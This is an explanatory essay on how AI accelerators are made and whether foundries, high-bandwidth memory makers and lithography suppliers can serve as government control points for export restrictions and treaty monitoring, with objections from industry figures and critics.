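# Chip factories, high-bandwidth memory and lithography as control points when many firms design AI chips

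## How an AI chip is made and who makes each part

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of accelerators wired together in data centres, and they need more to run the finished models for users. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful accelerators, and of the machines that make them, to China. Nvidia, an American company, dominated accelerator design at the time. Today AMD, Google and Amazon in the US and Huawei in China, among others, also design accelerators, so a rule aimed at one designer covers less of the world's computing power than it did then.

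Some argue that the number of firms designing AI chips hardly matters, because nearly all of them depend on the same few suppliers: the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the circuits. Each is a chokepoint, an unavoidable step in the supply chain controlled by so few firms that a government can act through them. Critics reply that this leverage weakens over time, since a country cut off from a supplier will try to replace it. Judging between the two positions requires knowing something about what is inside an accelerator and what export law allows a government to do about it.

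### From a design to a logic die

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that people use "chip" for both a die, meaning one piece of silicon, and the complete packaged device. An accelerator is a package in which one or more logic dies in the middle do the calculating, stacks of memory dies sit beside them, and a base underneath carries the wiring between the two. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

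The designer's engineers first decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have and how data will reach them, then lay out the transistors and wires in software. Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for video games and can run almost any AI workload. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips with a narrower purpose. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, found that GPUs remain the flexible default, while custom chips do better on work that changes little and comes in very large volumes. Big cloud companies have plenty of such work, which partly explains why they began designing chips.

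American firms sell chip designers nearly all their specialised software, and the British company Arm licenses many of the ready-made circuit blocks they build on. But software and licensed designs are easier to pass around than machinery. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to chip chokepoints that uses industry data from around 2021, notes that the American lead in design software has not kept China or anyone else out of chip design.

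All this work produces a set of files. Most designers own no factory and send the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. When TSMC opened in 1987, it promised never to sell chips under its own name, so that it would never compete with its customers. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, including AI GPUs and custom AI chips. Its two rivals in the most advanced manufacturing, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the US, also make chips of their own design. Another foundry, GlobalFoundries, dropped out of this competition in 2018, when it gave up on its next advanced process. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes logic dies for Huawei on older technology.

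A die begins at the foundry as one small patch of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Lithography draws the circuit on it. ASML describes its lithography machines as projectors. Light passes through a mask, a blueprint of the pattern at four times its final size, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints again, until copies of one layer's pattern cover the whole disc. Other machines lay down thin films and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and a finished chip may take 100 or more such rounds. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells EUV machines. For coarser layers, foundries use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are sold by ASML and a smaller Japanese competitor, Nikon.

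A node is a generation of manufacturing process, with a name such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number originally referred to the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, according to Moore's article *The Node Is Nonsense* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Each generation made features about 30% smaller in both directions, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and so doubled the number that fit in the same space. In the mid-1990s, the names stopped matching the actual dimensions. Transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates, and Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates. A smaller number still means a denser process from the same manufacturer, but transistors per square millimetre are a better way to compare different manufacturers. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P, a process in its 3 nm family, fits about 224 million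 transistors into a square millimetre, while the best process SMIC has in mass production fits 113 million.

Accelerators are generally made slightly behind the leading-edge node, the newest and densest in production. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in 2025 and is developing two further generations, A16 and A14. It made most of the 2024 and 2025 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon on its 5 nm and 3 nm families.

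Density is one way to get more computing out of a die. Size is another, but a die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, roughly the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Long before that limit, size costs yield, the share of manufactured units that work. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the simplest model gives a yield of

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose, purely for illustration, one defect in every ten square centimetres. Then 45% of eight-square-centimetre dies would work, against 67% of dies half that size. Huawei appears to have made this calculation. Its 2025 accelerator used two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the next one uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, since Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

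### Why accelerators need high-bandwidth memory

A processor can only work on data that has reached it, and for decades processors have improved faster than the memory that supplies them. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years, while its memory bandwidth (the amount of data memory can deliver per second) grew 1.6-fold every two years. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold. The gap is smaller for Nvidia alone. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) report that from 2012 to 2022 its speed at arithmetic on 64-bit numbers grew 80-fold and its bandwidth 17-fold.

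Language models run into the memory wall because of how they produce text. The chip first processes the whole prompt in parallel, in a stage called prefill, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a stage called decode. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory again.

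A model with 70 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes. Nvidia's B300 can read 8 terabytes per second and perform 13.5 million billion low-precision operations per second. Reading the weights once therefore takes about 4.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition per weight, takes about a hundredth of a millisecond. By this rough calculation, a chip serving a single user would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

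Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. The benefit is limited because the model also keeps a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, and the chip must reread each user's cache for every token it produces for that user. Patel and Singh calculate that for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the cache of one very long conversation (128,000 tokens) takes up 43 gigabytes, more than the compressed weights in the example above.

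High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same basic technology as a laptop's working memory, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), but arranges it differently. In an ordinary computer, the DRAM sits on separate chips some distance from the processor and exchanges data with it through a narrow channel on the circuit board. HBM manufacturers stack DRAM dies, connect them with tiny vertical wires through the silicon, and put a logic die at the bottom to manage the flow of data to and from the processor. The stack sits right beside the processor, close enough for a connection thousands of wires wide.

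The width is what makes it fast. A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each. The HBM4 standard, according to its announcement on Business Wire, allows 2,048 connections at 8 gigabits per second, which works out at about 2 terabytes per second. A current memory module for an ordinary server manages about 0.05. Figures from Ma and Patterson show how the generations have progressed:

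| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes per second) | Most dies per stack | Largest capacity per stack (gibibytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

Taller stacks and denser dies are harder to make, which has raised the price of HBM. A gigabyte cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper. In 2026 the price of all memory jumped. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a commentary that argues for stricter export controls, puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

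AMD began the work that led to HBM in the mid-2000s, and the South Korean company SK Hynix produced the first stack in 2013. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron now make almost all of the world's supply. CXMT, China's leading DRAM manufacturer, is some generations behind them. A few designers, including Cerebras and Groq, have tried to do without HBM by filling the processor itself with fast memory. Both companies had to add external DRAM later, when language models became too large to fit on the chip.

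### Joining the parts

Logic dies and HBM stacks are made in different factories, often in different countries. Advanced packaging mounts them on one base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Its key component is the interposer, a thin layer under the dies with far denser wiring than a circuit board could hold. The classic interposer is a single sheet of silicon. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page gives its maximum size as about 2,700 square millimetres, a little over three full-sized logic dies. For bigger packages, TSMC makes the interposer from a cheaper material and embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be densest.

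Packaging has become another way to add computing power, since a designer who cannot make a die any larger can put several side by side. This is risky because a fault at this late stage can ruin a package full of good dies and expensive memory.

Governments can restrict HBM stacks separately from processors because, as AI Frontiers notes, a memory maker sells HBM as a finished product before anyone attaches it to a processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* accordingly tracks three inputs to estimate how much of the world's capacity each designer uses: logic wafers from TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm families, CoWoS packaging, and HBM.

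The main firms at each step are these:

| Step | Firms |
|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US); SMIC (China), on older technology |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US); CXMT (China), on older generations |
| Advanced packaging | chiefly TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) for EUV; ASML and Nikon (Japan) for immersion DUV, the most capable older type |
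| Machines for depositing and etching layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |

The last row gets less attention than ASML, but much of American legal power depends on it. Lin found that American firms supplied at least 90% of the market for several kinds of deposition tool. A foundry in Taiwan or South Korea would struggle to run a production line without these firms' tools.

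### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs most American export controls on technology. It does this mainly through export licences, which allow a seller to send a given item to a given buyer abroad. Most goods don't need a licence, but sellers have to apply for one if the goods are on BIS's control lists or are going to certain destinations. BIS can refuse the application or set conditions. For example, its recent policy on the H200, an Nvidia accelerator, requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers.

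The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign companies, organisations and individuals that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods under US jurisdiction needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A Chinese chipmaker on the list may therefore be unable to buy equipment that an unlisted Chinese chipmaker can still get.

Most advanced chips sold to buyers in Asia never enter the US, so both tools would be weak if they covered only goods that pass through the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. For example, if a Taiwanese foundry uses American machines to make a die for a Chinese designer, BIS can require a licence for the sale, even though neither company is American and the die never enters the US. There are several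 such rules, each with its own list of goods and buyers. One from December 2024 covers chipmaking machines and goes further than most, because a machine need only contain a chip made with US technology to be covered. It exempts firms based in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls, leaving much of the control over those firms' exports to their own governments.

### Compute governance

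Export controls are one form of compute governance, which means using control over computing power ("compute") to influence who develops AI and how. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard account of why governance should target hardware. An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy almost for free and no government can withdraw once it is public. In the 1970s, the US tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one user can use at a time.

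Sastry and colleagues based their case on four properties. Large computing clusters are detectable, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Their supply chain is also concentrated in very few firms. The paper rated compute "high" on all four properties, and neither data nor algorithms above "medium" on any. Those ratings are judgement rather than measurement, though the contrast is hard to dispute.

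They also acknowledged that controlling compute has limits. Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less hardware, and some dangerous specialised models need little computing power. Restrictions give their targets a motive to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Controlling compute can also threaten privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it.

Of the four properties, supply-chain concentration depends most on the state of the industry. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues could still list chip design as a concentrated step, along with fabrication at TSMC and EUV machines from ASML. Nvidia then held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. New accelerator designers make chip design less concentrated, but they do not by themselves reduce the concentration in fabrication or EUV machines.

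## The case that control moves upstream as designers multiply

More designers would loosen a government's grip on AI hardware only if that grip had to run through designers. The argument for controlling suppliers instead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Accelerator design is spreading to more firms.
2. The new designs still need the same few inputs: logic dies, HBM, advanced packaging and, behind them all, ASML's lithography machines.
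3. The firms that supply these inputs sit in countries whose governments can regulate them.
4. Governments therefore keep their leverage, but have to use it further up the supply chain.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises. The first explains only why governments might need to control suppliers, since that control would work just as well if Nvidia still designed every accelerator.

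### How far design has spread

In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about two-thirds of the computing power in a comparison of five designers by Voronoi's *Ranked*:

| Designer | Computing power shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

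One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers the same five designers, converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. A chip's real performance can be quite different from these peak figures. The number of chips is also uncertain because designers rarely disclose it. Most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two, and its Amazon estimates are the least certain. Meta and Microsoft also have custom accelerators, but Epoch AI finds they produce far fewer than Google or Amazon.

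Nvidia's 90% share in early 2024 covered only data-centre GPUs, which excludes Google's and Amazon's chips, so comparing it with the 65.5% exaggerates the fall. But there are other signs that design is spreading. Google now sells access to its TPUs to outside customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Anthropic committed to up to a million TPUs in October 2025, and Meta entered talks on a multibillion-dollar deal the following February. New designers can also hire other firms to help. Broadcom has long worked with Google on the TPU, and Epoch AI lists Marvell and Alchip among the firms that support Amazon's Trainium.

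But four of the five designers are American, and those four account for 97% of the total. All four are directly subject to US law, so the spread of design has reduced the US government's control only slightly so far. The first premise matters mainly for Huawei and other Chinese designers, and for any large designer that emerges in a third country.

### How concentrated the inputs are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares, in per cent:

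$$HHI = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. US competition authorities call a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

HBM has three makers. If the largest has 57% of the market and the others have 22% and 21%, the index is

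$$57^2 + 22^2 + 21^2 = 3{,}249 + 484 + 441 = 4{,}174$$

or about the same as 2.4 equal firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same score for HBM, in a comparison of the whole AI supply chain as it stood in July 2026:

| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
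| HBM | largest maker, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Chip design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

The packaging score is TSMC's 90% share squared. Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small firms that the sources group together, so the true figure is slightly higher. Akimitsu gives no score for advanced logic dies, only a 92% share for Taiwan from a 2021 study. Epoch AI puts TSMC's own share of advanced fabrication at about 90%.

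Concentration is clearly higher upstream than among cloud companies or AI developers, but it is not always higher than in accelerator design. The same sum for the five designers in the first table is about 4,800, which is higher than the score for HBM. If concentration alone gave governments leverage, they would have little reason to turn from chip designers to memory makers.

The better argument for turning to memory makers is that they are harder to replace, which an index of current market shares measures poorly. Google and Amazon, which use partners to help design their chips and TSMC to make the dies, now supply about a quarter of the computing power in the first table. No newcomer has won a comparable share of HBM, and one would need its own factories to do so. Akimitsu defends the index by arguing that each market it compares is a single production step with few or no substitutes.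 That is fair for EUV machines but less obviously true of packaging and memory, where other firms already make worse but usable products.

For the third premise, the number of governments matters more than the number of firms. South Korean companies make nearly four-fifths of the world's HBM and an American company makes the rest, so the HBM index rises above 6,500 when calculated by country instead of by firm. The governments of South Korea, the US, Taiwan (for TSMC) and the Netherlands (for ASML) have direct authority over the main suppliers of all these inputs, although they may disagree about how to use it. Akimitsu points out that competition law is little help to the US because most of these firms are abroad. That leaves export controls and subsidies for domestic production.

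### Memory and packaging are specific to AI

A government that restricts an input also affects everyone else who buys it. Epoch AI estimated that the four big American designers took over 90% of the 2025 supply of HBM by value and over 90% of CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of logic wafers from the 3 nm and 5 nm families.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated what the designers used by working out how many chips each had sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and adding the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. They then multiplied by what each chip requires, based on factors such as the area of its dies, the share of dies that work and the gigabytes of HBM.

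They estimated total supply differently for each input. For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer and scaled the result up to include other foundries. For HBM, they used Micron's public estimates of the market's size, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so they used figures from industry analysts, who estimated that it nearly doubled during 2025, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month.

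The three inputs enter a chip at different times. A foundry makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, while packaging takes place about eight weeks before. The researchers shifted each supply window to match, which gave these totals for chips produced in 2025:

| Input | Supply available for 2025 chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
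| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

Finally, they ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, and reported the median.

Many of the inputs are educated guesses. The researchers did not count parts that Google and Amazon had in stock, so their use is probably a little higher than estimated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for packaging, 80 to 85%, after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025. The remainder includes use by designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Huawei, Meta and Microsoft, so it is not all idle capacity or non-AI use. Errors of this size barely affect the contrast between more than four-fifths and about one-eighth.

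Accelerators use about 400,000 of the world's 3.3 million advanced wafers, or 12%. If foundries switched 1% of all advanced wafers from phones to accelerators, the supply of accelerator logic would grow by about 8%. A government that wanted to limit AI chips through foundries would have to notice shifts of this size in a much bigger flow of phone, PC and networking chips. A crude cap on foundry output would mostly hit those other products, while a cap on HBM or CoWoS would affect almost nothing but AI. Accelerator orders would also be harder to hide in HBM or CoWoS production, because much less of it goes to other products.

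Memory also accounts for most of the cost of an accelerator's components. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If the errors in every cost estimate pushed HBM's share the same way, the 2025 figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, while logic's stayed at 13% or 14%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

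These shares determine what a government could achieve by making an input more expensive, for example with a tax. In Akimitsu's model, a 1% rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the product by that input's share of the cost, so a 10% rise in the price of HBM would add about 6% to the component cost of an accelerator, while the same rise for logic dies would add little more than 1%. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost. Even a steep price rise would hardly matter to the buyer, but the chip couldn't be made without gallium. A government could therefore use either the price or the supply of HBM as leverage, but would have to threaten the supply of logic dies.

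### The move to 3 nm

The 12% figure for logic covers accelerators made mostly on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that all the main accelerator families are moving to N3, TSMC's 3 nm family, in 2026. Nvidia is moving with Rubin, AMD already moved with the MI350X, and Google's newer TPUs also use N3. Before this shift, most demand for N3 came from consumer electronics. AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and a projected 86% in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

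The 12% and 60% figures measure different things, so AI's share of advanced logic hasn't necessarily jumped from one to the other. Epoch AI's figure also covers the 5 nm family and counts only accelerators from four designers. SemiAnalysis looks at N3 alone and counts "AI-related" wafers, which may be a wider category. Still, on the process that now matters most for new accelerators, the foundry is no longer mainly a supplier to phone companies, and a restriction on N3 would do less damage outside AI than it would have in 2024.

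SemiAnalysis expects demand for TSMC's N3 process to exceed nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. It also expects people to buy fewer phones as memory gets more expensive, and TSMC to give the freed capacity to accelerators. Moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers would be enough for about 700,000 extra Rubin GPUs. HBM has no comparable reserve, because AI already buys nearly all of it. Phones may also provide a reserve of capacity at each new process. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple will take 48% of TSMC's 2 nm output, so accelerators will again share capacity with a very large phone business when they move to that process.

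### Refusing supply and attaching conditions

Governments can use their hold on suppliers to refuse inputs to certain buyers, attach conditions to what they allow, or count chips as factories make them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew a similar distinction in 2019, which Akimitsu applies to AI. A state with authority over the central points of an economic network can cut off its rivals, which they call the chokepoint effect, or learn from what flows through them, which they call the panopticon effect.

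Refusal is the simplest. A standard accelerator needs all its inputs, so withholding any one stops production unless the designer can do without it, as a few have tried to do with HBM. But every supplier of that input has to take part. ASML can withhold EUV machines by itself, but withholding HBM takes all three makers, the smallest of which has about a fifth of the market. Huawei shipped about 3% of the computing power in the first table, so a single memory maker that kept selling could probably meet its needs several times over. For an embargo, the number of firms that could each break it alone matters more than the HHI, which at 4,174 is high by the standards of competition law.

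Refusing to sell is more effective during a shortage, because the buyer can't easily find another supplier with stock to spare. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has been since. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. The shortage is so severe that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to go in them. Offers that large also give newcomers, including Chinese firms, a reason to enter the market.

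A government can use the same power more mildly by allowing a sale on condition that the chip or its buyer meets some requirement. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes that governments require new accelerators to report their location through a mechanism the owner cannot switch off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work. The chip answers messages from servers at known locations around the world, and the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server, since no signal travels faster than light. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from an approved location, so the key needs strong physical protection.

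That protection isn't ready. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state working in secret. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues used the same estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* because they had seen so little progress.

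A condition imposed at the foundry would cover all of its customers, including designers that enter the market after the government writes the rule, which is an advantage over negotiating with each designer. But the designer has to build the mechanism into the chip, and the foundry or an inspector has to check that it is there. The foundry may struggle to do so, because it is unclear more generally whether a foundry can tell what it is making.

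### Counting chips from the factory

The most ambitious plans would use the supply chain to keep a record of every new accelerator. One is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty, led by the US and China, would ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computation. Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the ban, so any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

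Under the draft, monitoring would start when factories make the HBM and logic dies and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chip is installed in a declared data centre. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. Chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules, and even transfers between members would need the consent of both the US and China. An accelerator is useful for only a few years, but a country that built a factory and then left the treaty could go on producing chips for much longer. The two governments could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips to stop any country from stockpiling them before leaving.

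Scher, Abecassis and colleagues take their precedents from arms control. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to inspect because nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does. For now, inspectors with access to the design would recognise an accelerator by its large amount of HBM and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Taiwan is a diplomatic problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but usually cannot join treaties as a state. It did not join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under its present status, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the US, and the researchers suggest something similar for chips.

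Scher and Thiergart give several reasons to start at the factory rather than simply look for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so a search would have to find small sites as well as large ones. The factories are few, and their locations are well known.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six included tracking chip production, but only three included inspections of chip factories and only two included export controls on chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten view production control favourably. They argue that, in the worst case, governments could halt new production altogether because there are only a handful of chip factories, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers. They also think that nobody could build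 a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. But they assessed only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that a government would face in imposing these controls.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, argues that if a treaty would depend on having few factories to watch, governments should keep the number low now, whether or not they ever sign one. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain a "governance asset" and wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. At a minimum, Barnett says, governments should allow exports of this equipment only to countries that would probably accept inspections later. Barnett rates losing the ability to track new production as difficult but not impossible to reverse.

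Using the supply chain to monitor a treaty is in tension with using it for embargoes. The treaty needs China as a partner, with inspectors in both Chinese and Taiwanese factories. Export controls against China give it a reason to build more factories of its own and to distrust the countries that would send inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge China's growing domestic supply chain but think monitoring would be feasible anyway. It probably would be if China cooperated. Without its cooperation, inspectors could account only for the chips that depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

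### The chips already in use

Factory control has no effect on the many chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The chips' locations are less well known than their owners. A catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered only 15% of the chips.

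Most of the computing power would be fairly easy to control by other means. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. All five are American companies with a lot to lose, and the US could require them to report their chips.

The remainder is harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because their cooling plants are large. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would fail first at finding hidden chips.

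The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would take 16 H100s about two years, but 1,000 H100s at the same efficiency would need about 12 days. A site too small for satellites to pick out could therefore break the treaty's main limit in under two weeks.

One reply is that older chips will soon make up only a small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, chips that existed when tracking began would make up 40% of the world's computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. This is reassuring if the aim is to influence who leads in AI, since a rival with a shrinking share falls behind, but much less so if the aim is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues reject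 the reply for that reason, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since a million hidden chips can do the same work however many monitored ones there are. A cap on new production, which their own draft allows, would also slow the decline in the older chips' share.

Barnett accepts that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold, and wants governments to start on both now. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a government that waits two years to start counting chips at the factory will have about six times as much untracked capacity to find as one that starts now.

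## The case that upstream control is temporary or self-defeating

Upstream control is useful only while the suppliers are few and China cannot replace them. Some critics think refusing to sell to China shortens that period. Others say it would end anyway because countries rarely keep a technology to themselves for long. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, adds that controlling hardware does little to help a government regulate AI at home. China has also shown that it can withhold materials in return. These objections are independent of one another, and several of the critics support some export controls.

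### A protected market for Chinese suppliers

A Chinese chipmaker that is free to choose will buy lithography machines from ASML, because a weaker domestic machine would lower its yield. The Chinese toolmaker then earns little and, perhaps more importantly, has no busy production line on which to find and fix its machine's faults. A ban on ASML's sales forces the chipmaker to buy the domestic machine and help improve it, and after some years ASML has a competitor it might not otherwise have had. The same reasoning applies to memory and accelerators.

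ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that tighter restrictions would push China to create competing tools. In April 2026, US lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling or servicing immersion DUV machines in China. The following month, Fouquet told Reuters that someone left in a desert without food would soon plant a garden, according to *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines.

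In a November 2026 interview, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), Fouquet accepted that governments should protect very advanced technology. He objected to leaving a country so little hope that it doubles or triples its own efforts. He thought selling older machines to China would keep it dependent, and noted that ASML had held close to 100% of the Chinese market for almost 30 years.

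Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says much the same about accelerators. In May 2025 he told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and "effectively closed to US industry". A year later he told CNBC that Nvidia had largely handed that market to Huawei. On 1 December 2026, in remarks prepared for two House committees, he warned that a protected home market would let Huawei build scale and technical standards (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). He compared this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the US gave up its lead to China.

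Both companies lose sales under the controls. China accounted for a third of ASML's sales in 2025, and ASML expected that share to fall to a fifth in 2026. But some people who don't sell hardware also support the argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Ball judged that the chip controls had "worked reasonably well" so far. He thought they had also made China redouble its investment in chips, and that a separate Chinese computing industry was inevitable. He argued that once this industry exists, the US can no longer use compute as a tool of foreign policy.

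One reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund of more than 100 billion yuan, and the next year it made integrated circuits a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan. Liu Gang, chief economist at a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told Global Times in May 2026 that China would reach its goal of independent industrial development "with or without external blockades". If Liu is right, the controls can affect when China becomes independent but not whether it does.

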